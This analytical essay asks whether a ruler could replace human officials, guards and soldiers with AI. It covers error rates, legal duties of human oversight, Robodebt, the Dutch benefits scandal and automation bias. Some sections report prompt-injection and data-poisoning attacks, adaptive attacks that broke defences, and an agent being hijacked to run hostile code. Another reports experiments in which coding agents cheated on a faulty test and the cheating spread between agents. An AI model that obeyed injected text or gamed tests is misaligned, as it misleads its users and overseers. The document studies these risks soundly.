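A fair comparison has to count the mistakes that staff already make. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40 percent of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are wrong, and that 44 percent of food stamp denials are incorrect. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that states made on time fell from 90 to 52 percent. An agency that makes 10 million decisions a year with a 20 percent error rate gets 2 million wrong, and cutting the rate to 1 percent would reduce that to 100,000. AI has not shown a 1 percent error rate on real casework. Afane and colleagues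 achieved 11 percent, which is still lower than the estimates for people, but they used artificial questions that aren't directly comparable with real files.

AI is also improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, and Mollick writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The 50-step arithmetic suggests that progress could seem sudden to people working in an office. If a system made a tenth as many mistakes per step, it would spoil one file in twenty instead of two in five, and the office might go from needing most of its staff to needing few of them within a couple of model releases.

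A ruler can abolish most of the obstacles in the sceptical case by decree, but he cannot make AI reliable that way. He can still decide how reliable it has to be before he uses it. Courts and voters tend to raise that standard, particularly after scandals such as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the false accusations of fraud against Dutch parents. A ruler who mainly wants obedience may set it much lower, since a wrongly refused benefit harms the claimant far more than it harms him.

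He would worry more about errors that threaten his own position, such as lost revenue or armed machines that stop working during an uprising. He would still compare the machines with the people he has, and he might count a soldier's refusal to shoot as an error, where a court would count a wrongful shooting as one. If he thinks his soldiers would refuse one time in five, machines that break down one time in ten may seem safer. This holds only if the breakdowns are accidental, because opponents who could cause them would do so when he needed the machines most.

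## Manipulation by adversaries as a reason to keep human enforcers

Foreign states, criminals and rebels have reasons to manipulate the systems that guard a government. Some sceptics therefore conclude that a prudent ruler would keep human soldiers and police even if AI made fewer mistakes.

An *adversarial attack* is input or tampering designed to make an AI system behave as the attacker wants. People can be manipulated too, so the sceptical argument works only if a thousand machines are easier to manipulate than a thousand people.

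### Ways to turn an AI system against its owner

Some attacks mislead a system's sensors. Changing an image in ways a person would barely notice can make recognition software mistake one object for another, so a camera might miss a weapon or report one that isn't there.

Other attacks use text. Language models receive their instructions and their reading material in the same form, and they sometimes confuse the two. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and an AI agent that reads the text may carry out the instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which hidden text got an assistant to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. A police system that reads tips from the public would be exposed in the same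 way, since anyone can send a tip.

An attacker can also tamper with the data from which a model learns, so that every copy has the flaw before anyone deploys it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions attacks that add only a few hundred malicious documents. Insiders could do something similar, and Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce might derive from a few systems that someone had made secretly loyal to himself.

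An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need to fool the AI. If he has a commander's password, the system follows his orders because it is supposed to follow the commander's.

Adversaries can also interfere with drones. *Jamming* drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and *spoofing* sends false navigation signals so that the drone miscalculates its position. A drone that steers itself can fly without the radio link, but it depends more on image recognition, which attackers can mislead.

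### How well defences hold

Developers have made prompt injection harder. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such attacks succeeded less often over time. But Help Net Security reported that attackers still succeeded about half the time if they had ten attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to follow hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

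Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual odds are better for the defender, because nobody beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, including the exact action they had to cause. But a foreign intelligence service might know nearly as much, and would have far more time than the three weeks of the competition.

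Defences often look strong because their developers test them on a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two defences that let through as little as 1 percent of the attacks on such a list. Both failed more than 95 percent of the time against attackers who adapted to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of this kind. One broke all eight of the published defences it tested, and the other broke all twelve.

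*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from AI models and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but ordinary software that checked each answer for the secrets before releasing it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A ruler could use similar checks for simple rules, such as one that stops a drone from firing inside the palace grounds. A check that can tell whether a crowd is really attacking would be much harder to write, because it would need the same judgement as the AI it was checking.

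Newer models are still vulnerable. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent to run hostile code in up to 80 percent of his attempts, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told him the agent was working as designed. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

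All these tests involved software agents that read text or operate computers. The results are good evidence about an automated tax office, but weaker evidence about armed robots, which would read less text from strangers and which an attacker might have to approach in person.

### One flaw in a thousand posts

The central argument for human enforcers is that AI guards would be prone to correlated failure, since all copies of a system share its flaws. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 human guards, and an attacker needs 500 of them to seize the capital. The attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each guard, independently of the others. On average, he would corrupt about 50. His chance of corrupting at least 500 is less than 1 in 10^300.

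Now suppose the ruler replaces the guards with 1,000 machines that all run the same AI model, and the attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding an attack that works on it. Each machine is harder to corrupt than a guard was. But an attack that works on one works on all of them, so the attacker has a 2 percent chance of taking control of the whole force.

The ruler could instead buy five different models and give each of them 200 posts. The attacker would then need to defeat three. If each has a 2 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability that at least three fail is

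10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008 percent. This is roughly 250 times safer than a single model, although still far more dangerous than the human guards. Five models also give the attacker more chances to do limited damage. The probability that at least one fails is almost 10 percent, which matters if that model happens to control the palace gates.

These results depend much more on the assumption that failures are independent than on the 5 percent and 2 percent figures. Even if each guard had a 20 percent chance of being corrupted, the guards would be almost perfectly safe as a group. But if the guards influence one another, or if the five models share flaws, the calculation can be wrong by a huge factor.

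### Different models with the same weaknesses

Researchers outside security have also argued that shared software can be harmful even when it is accurate. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule may look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than several less accurate rules would, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. This is usually called *algorithmic monoculture*.

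*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The standard formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors, here about 0.68. With 1,000 copies, the effective number would still be below 1.5.

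Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises all forecasters, human or not, makes them err in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one should have expected.

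Shared vulnerability to attacks matters more for a ruler's security than shared errors. Dziemian and colleagues measured it directly by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against weak models seldom worked on strong ones, and none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

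Suppose an attacker facing the five-model force has a 2 percent chance of beating the strongest model, and an attack that beats it has a 44 percent chance of working on each of the other four. He needs to beat at least two of those four, which happens about 59 percent of the time, so his overall chance is about 1.2 percent, or 150 times what it would be if the models were independent. If the 44 percent is raised to 81 percent, his overall chance is almost 2 percent, and the four extra suppliers give the ruler almost no added protection.

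This calculation may be too pessimistic. The comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so a buyer can choose models that seldom fail together. He would have to test how the models behave, because he could learn little from the number of companies that supply them.

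### Failures that spread from one agent to another

AI agents can also fail together because they influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test and allowed them to stop and report the problem.

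In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In a later experiment, agents shared a record of their teammates' work, and 94 percent of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the rejected cheats in the record, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

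The planted agent is a reasonable stand-in for one guard that an enemy has corrupted. If a ruler tested his AI guards one at a time and found that 7 percent broke the rules, he might expect about 70 rule-breakers in a force of 1,000. That estimate could be off by a factor of ten if the guards read one another's reports.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, and none of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Cheating to pass a faulty test is also very different from turning a weapon on one's owner, and the agents were unusually tempted to cheat because honest work always failed. Still, the experiments show that nobody can estimate the reliability of a group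 of agents by testing each one alone.

### How independent human guards are

Vaid compares the agents with people, who also break rules more often after they see signs that others have done so. Davidson points out that soldiers want to end up on the winning side. A guard who would never desert alone may therefore desert within an hour if he thinks the rest of his unit is leaving.

This removes much of the guards' advantage in the worked example. If there is a 2 percent chance of a crisis in which most guards expect the others to desert, the ruler is about as likely to lose his force as he would be with 1,000 copies of one model.

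The security argument is also in tension with the sceptics' argument from leverage. It relies on guards acting independently when an enemy tries to corrupt them, but state workers have leverage over a ruler because they can refuse an order together. If each member of a force decided independently, with a 5 percent chance of refusing, a mass refusal would almost never happen.

Human guards may be hard for an outsider to bribe and still able to turn against the ruler as a group, because secret bribery and open refusal spread differently. A conspirator has to approach guards one by one, and any of them might inform on him. If each of 500 guards had only a 1 percent chance of reporting the approach, the probability that none did would be about 0.7 percent. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd don't need to keep it secret, and their comrades can see them do it. This combination is good for the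 public, though a ruler may see it as a bad one.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of the company's own AI tools during the theft. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

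The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) traces the attack to an employee who downloaded a tool in June that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company and downloaded its "assignment" onto his work computer.

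*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on October 20 the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more employees' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the theft. The first 233 million units of one currency left Binance's wallets in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours later.

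Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reused credentials. He also pointed out that an employee who realises he has fallen for a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would mean telling his employer he was looking for another job.

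Sceptics can cite the theft as an example of an organisation's own AI helping attackers get further inside it. But the attackers gained access to the tool by deceiving a person, and a company with no AI might have lost the money too. Binance has not published enough about the tool to show how much difference it made.

One of the largest thefts in history seems to have interrupted Binance's use of AI for only days. Within a week, Binance announced that it had rebuilt the tool and its access controls, and that it was spending more on AI to detect attacks.

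### Whether a ruler would keep his guards

Not all officials who understand the danger conclude that people must stay. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who said his department no longer had the staff to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who must review or approve what an AI system decides. He wanted to give AI agents "minimal privileges" and monitor them continuously. Budget cuts had in effect ruled out human review at his department before anyone had solved prompt injection. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, called the security threat real and wanted to keep people involved.

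Limiting an AI agent's privileges is a better safeguard for a farm agency than for a police force. An agent that can only read crop reports does little harm if someone hijacks it, but a machine that replaces an armed officer has to be able to use force, so its owner can't make it safe by taking that power away.

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, mainly to prevent coups. This would also make a ruler safer from hackers, provided that the models really differ. But it would give more companies access to his armed forces, so a ruler who trusts nobody might prefer a single model under his own control, even though one attack could defeat it.

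Whether a ruler replaces his human guards with AI depends on whom he fears. A foreign hacker who disables an AI palace guard still has to get somebody into the palace, whereas a disloyal commander is already there with troops. Forethought observes that human allegiance must be "earned and maintained", while designers could build loyalty into an AI workforce. If a ruler puts the chance of a mutiny at 5 percent and the chance of a successful hack at 2 percent, replacing his guards looks safer even if the 2 percent is accurate. An elected government with a loyal army and powerful foreign enemies would probably keep its human soldiers, but citizens of such a government have less need of soldiers who might refuse orders.

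The threat of manipulation could last longer than most of the frictions in the sceptical case. A ruler can't remove it by decree, any more than he can remove ordinary errors, and several years of work on prompt injection have reduced the problem without solving it. But it gives him a reason to keep only some of his human guards. He might put machines in 900 of the 1,000 posts and fill the rest with the 100 most loyal people, giving them separate radios and weapons that don't depend on the AI. These guards would have leverage over him if the machines failed, but on an ordinary day he could send the machines to break up a protest without asking the guards.

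## Laws that require a responsible human

Most democracies have laws that require a responsible person somewhere in the process of deciding whom to arrest or whose benefits to stop. These laws could cause a long delay for a ruler who wanted machines to make such decisions, because improvements in AI would not change the law.

Laws that require a responsible human exist because the state can enforce its decisions against people who never agreed to them. A woman whose disability benefit stops can usually ask the agency for its reasons, challenge them before a tribunal, and claim compensation if the agency broke the law. These steps are easier if a person made the decision. An official can explain how she read the evidence, a judge can question her, and her employer can discipline her if she was careless.

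A language model can write out reasons for a decision, although they may not describe how it reached that decision. The state can pay compensation without finding a guilty official. But punishing a model makes no sense, so any personal blame has to fall on someone who built, bought or approved it.

Legislators can also treat an official as having made a decision that a computer made. Australia's social security law attributes a computer program's decisions to the head of the department, who may never have heard of the case. An Australian court took the opposite approach in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer had received a letter generated from a template that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt. The judges held by two to one that the tax office had not made a decision, because no official had actually made up his mind.

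### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament that wants to automate a benefit office can pass a law allowing it.

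The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency might employ someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score, even though the bank formally decides on the loan. Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since loosened the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

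Germany has a stricter rule for its own officials. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for assessment. For example, a computer can issue the bill when a statute sets a fee of 50 euros for everyone who registers a car, but an official has to weigh the circumstances when a statute provides that the authority "may" order the demolition of an illegal building.

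Section 35a protects some state workers much more than others. Police law usually gives officers discretion about whether and how to intervene, so a rule like section 35a would keep people in those decisions. A separate law covers tax assessment and allows full automation unless something about a case calls for an official to look at it. A German government could therefore stop depending on many tax clerks without changing section 35a. Parliament could also change section 35a or make exceptions to it, because it is an ordinary statute.

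The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed duty of human oversight. The duty applies to "high-risk" uses, including many in policing, border control and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also requires that overseers remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

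These duties, which are meant to slow the removal of people from decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published a regulation that postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include many of the systems a ruler would want for his own protection.

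### Due process and the White House memo

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it set out a test for how much process the government owes. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and the burden it would place on the government.

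A test based on accuracy and cost offers less protection to human officials as AI gets better. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a claimant $10,000 and a hearing before a human official costs $500. If the hearing reduces the risk of error from 10 percent to 2 percent, it prevents an expected loss of $800, which is more than it costs. If AI has already reduced the risk to 3 percent, a hearing that lowers it to 2 percent prevents an expected loss of only $100. Judges don't work through such sums, and they also value giving people a chance to speak.

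Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets more specific federal rules. According to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, according to the National Law Review, and must also assess its effects, train people to oversee it, build in ways for them to intervene, and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. They must stop or pause any system that does not comply.

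Agencies can waive these requirements, though they must publish and justify the waivers. A president can also change the requirements easily. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo that was barely a year old, and the change did not need a vote in Congress. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compares the two memos and classes them as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into working procedures. The White House still used M-25-21 as a model in June 2026, when it directed officials in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to make the rules for AI in national security systems similar to those in M-25-21 where appropriate.

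### Human judgment over weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take this to mean that a person must approve every shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cited the directive and claimed that a human had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities.

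The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and that human judgment can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. A commander who sends a hundred autonomous drones into an area for an hour could meet the requirement for human judgment with that one decision.

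The directive does require three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver but gives Congress no veto. The directive covers only the Defense Department, so it would not apply to a city police force or an interior ministry that bought armed robots.

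Even so, the policy seems to keep some people in jobs that machines could do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security adds that such policies often reflect remaining technical weaknesses. But insofar as policy keeps the operator there, an order and perhaps a software update could remove her.

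That policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the government had not published a new version as of late September.

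The same dispatch relays a Washington Post report that, on the last day of UN talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats cut several provisions from a draft on autonomous weapons, including one under which people would review AI-chosen targets before an attack. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in November that both countries were also set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. Two of the states best able to build such weapons are therefore resisting the kind of law that would make human review hard to abandon.

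### Robodebt

Legal duties can delay automation only if someone enforces them before the harm is done. Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016. It looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported, and replaced much of the checking staff had done by hand. At its peak, the system started about 20,000 inquiries a week, as many as officials had once started in a year.

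The program used simple arithmetic, not AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other half. His yearly income was $26,000, so the program credited him with $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had earned nothing. He then appeared to have hidden income and to owe money. Unless he could find old payslips to disprove this, he received a bill.

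The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the number of people affected by Robodebt at half a million and the cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about 2 billion Australian dollars. Its *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters did not explain how the debts had arisen, so people could hardly challenge them.

Appeals worked for some people but did not stop the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the program, and because such rulings were not public, few other victims knew about them. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. Refunds followed in 2020.

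In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal", a passage Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body to monitor automated decisions. The government accepted 56 of them at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it promised only to consider a new legal framework.

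According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, that framework still didn't exist in September 2026, when Chaney, an independent, introduced her own bill. Meanwhile, the government had proposed a disability insurance bill that would allow more automated decisions, and UTS criticised the bill for its lack of safeguards. Personal accountability also came late. Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) records that the national anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. One of them had misled colleagues who were preparing a cabinet paper in 2015, eleven years before the report.

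### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is more troubling for advocates of human review, because officials were still checking applications. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no explanation of why an application had scored so high.

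The worst harm came from officials and the way they read the law, not from the model, which did not order anyone to repay money. If parents could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, the tax office often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also refused payment plans to many people it suspected of fraud. Parents lost jobs and homes, and by 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims.

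The national ombudsman published a damning report in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised her superiors that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but they did not act on her advice. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later, more than seven years after the model came into use.

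Parliament then gave the tax office more room to reduce repayments in cases of hardship and passed a law in 2022 that grants each recognised parent at least 30,000 euros. The government also set up a public register of its algorithms and gave the privacy regulator a new role in supervising them. Most of these measures compensate victims or make similar mistakes easier to discover, but don't stop agencies from automating.

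Both programmes ran for years despite a growing number of complaints, rulings and internal warnings. If a legal duty takes three to seven years to enforce, it delays the correction of automated decisions rather than their introduction. It may make the next minister more cautious, but a ruler who wants to get rid of his staff could do so before a court ruled. The Dutch officials also seem to have been a weak check on the state, since most of them had the power to ask questions but still sent the bills.

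### Reviewers who approve everything

A person who must approve a computer's decisions can easily become a rubber stamp. If she has to handle 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can approve a file with one click, but if she overrides the computer, she may have to explain why to her supervisor. If the computer is right 99 percent of the time, she will see 198 correct answers a day, which teaches her to expect the next one to be correct.

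Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this tendency in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. Students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to mention, whereas students without it noticed 97 percent of them. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, although reliable gauges showed that it was wrong.

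Training reduces the problem without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with advice that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the advice was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. No patient's health depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than they would at work.

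Government officials don't always defer to machines more than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch benefits scandal, which may have made them wary. The result also doesn't show that officials would catch a machine's mistakes, since people can defer too much to experts as well.

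Evidence from an actual agency is less encouraging. In 2014 Poland began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by the Panoptykon Foundation. Staff may have left some results unchanged because they were correct. But the study also attributes the low rate to a lack of time and fear of questions from superiors, which could lead staff to approve wrong results too.

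In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that a nominal overseer can make a bad system look acceptable and shift blame away from the people who chose it. Green would require agencies to prove in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that human oversight of it works. This would be a stronger barrier to automation than requiring a person's signature, because an agency that failed to produce the evidence could not automate at all.

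Budget cuts may eliminate even the nominal overseer's job. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas of the US Agriculture Department called a human in the loop "untenable" because of such cuts. Will reports that he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff. He was discussing the department's computer systems, not decisions on farm subsidies or food aid, and he would let agents run without a person only on well-protected networks with good risk management. He also favoured more regulation of AI. Still, his reasoning could apply to any office that has lost the staff who used to check its decisions.

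Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, who wanted to keep people in the loop, compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, after which "you are still responsible for the consequences". The comparison explains why someone should answer for what AI does, but one senior official could take that responsibility for a system that made every decision by itself.

### Signature, judgement and the power to refuse

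Most of these laws guarantee less than human judgement. Directive 3000.09 requires little more than a signature, since a commander can exercise judgement once and leave the rest to a weapon. NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" without specifying who makes the decisions. Article 22 requires real human involvement unless a legislature makes an exception. Section 35a reserves the most judgement for officials, but only where they have discretion. From December 2027, the AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system, except in national security.

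The kind of human approval the law requires determines how many people a ruler needs. The agency that makes 10 million decisions a year once needed about 5,700 staff to spend an hour on each. It would need about 950 reviewers if the law requires a serious ten-minute review of every decision, about 48 if a 30-second glance and a signature are enough, and one if a single official can approve the whole system in advance.

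Officials who sign decisions without really reviewing them still have some leverage if the decisions are invalid without their signatures. If all 48 signers refused together, they could halt 10 million decisions, whereas the 5,700 clerks would have had to organise thousands of people to do the same. But 48 people are much easier to vet for loyalty, and the ruler could replace them quickly because the work takes little skill. Their refusal would also matter only if courts treated unsigned decisions as void and other officials obeyed the courts. The ruler might even use emergency powers to suspend the signature requirement.

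To refuse in practice, a reviewer needs enough time to find a reason, the authority to act on it, and some assurance that she will keep her job. The AI Act covers the authority and part of the training. None of these rules specifically protects an official from dismissal for overriding a machine. Even New York's law against replacing state workers with AI, which protects their jobs, doesn't address what they may refuse to do. If one of the 48 refuses to sign an order, the ruler can reassign her files to the other 47.

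## Buying AI and getting it approved

Before a US agency can let AI decide benefit claims, it has to buy the system, check its security and test it, and several officials can stop the project along the way. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The government has since removed much of this delay, so procurement is a useful test of how long friction lasts once leaders try to remove it.

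### The steps and who can stop them

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wants a system that decides disability claims. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases, and the White House budget director added steps specific to AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025).

The purchase begins with a *requirement*, a statement of what the system has to do. Vought tells agencies to assemble a team with expertise in areas such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and law. The team lists the risks and makes a first judgement on whether the AI will be "high-impact". A system that decides disability claims would count as high-impact, so the testing duties from the previous section would apply. The project can end at this stage if the department's leaders lose interest or Congress doesn't fund it.

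The next step is *market research*. A contracting officer, who has the legal power to sign for the government, finds out what companies sell and may conclude that nothing is suitable. If something is suitable, the department publishes a *solicitation*, which invites bids and sets the terms. Among other things, the contract must forbid the supplier from training commercial models on the department's private data without the department's consent.

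After the contracting officer chooses a winner and signs the contract (the *award*), losing bidders can protest to GAO. A timely protest usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days, but the department can go ahead if the need is urgent.

If the system runs in a supplier's cloud, it also needs a security review from FedRAMP, a programme that checks cloud services once on behalf of the whole government. A senior VA official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an *authorization to operate*, the formal security approval a system needs before the department may use it. The official can refuse even if FedRAMP has approved the cloud service.

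The department's chief AI officer must make sure that high-impact systems are tested, but can exempt a small, temporary pilot. Once a system is running, staff monitor its performance, and the department can suspend it if it fails. FedRAMP also monitors suppliers, and since July 2026 its public listings have shown which ones are under orders to fix security problems.

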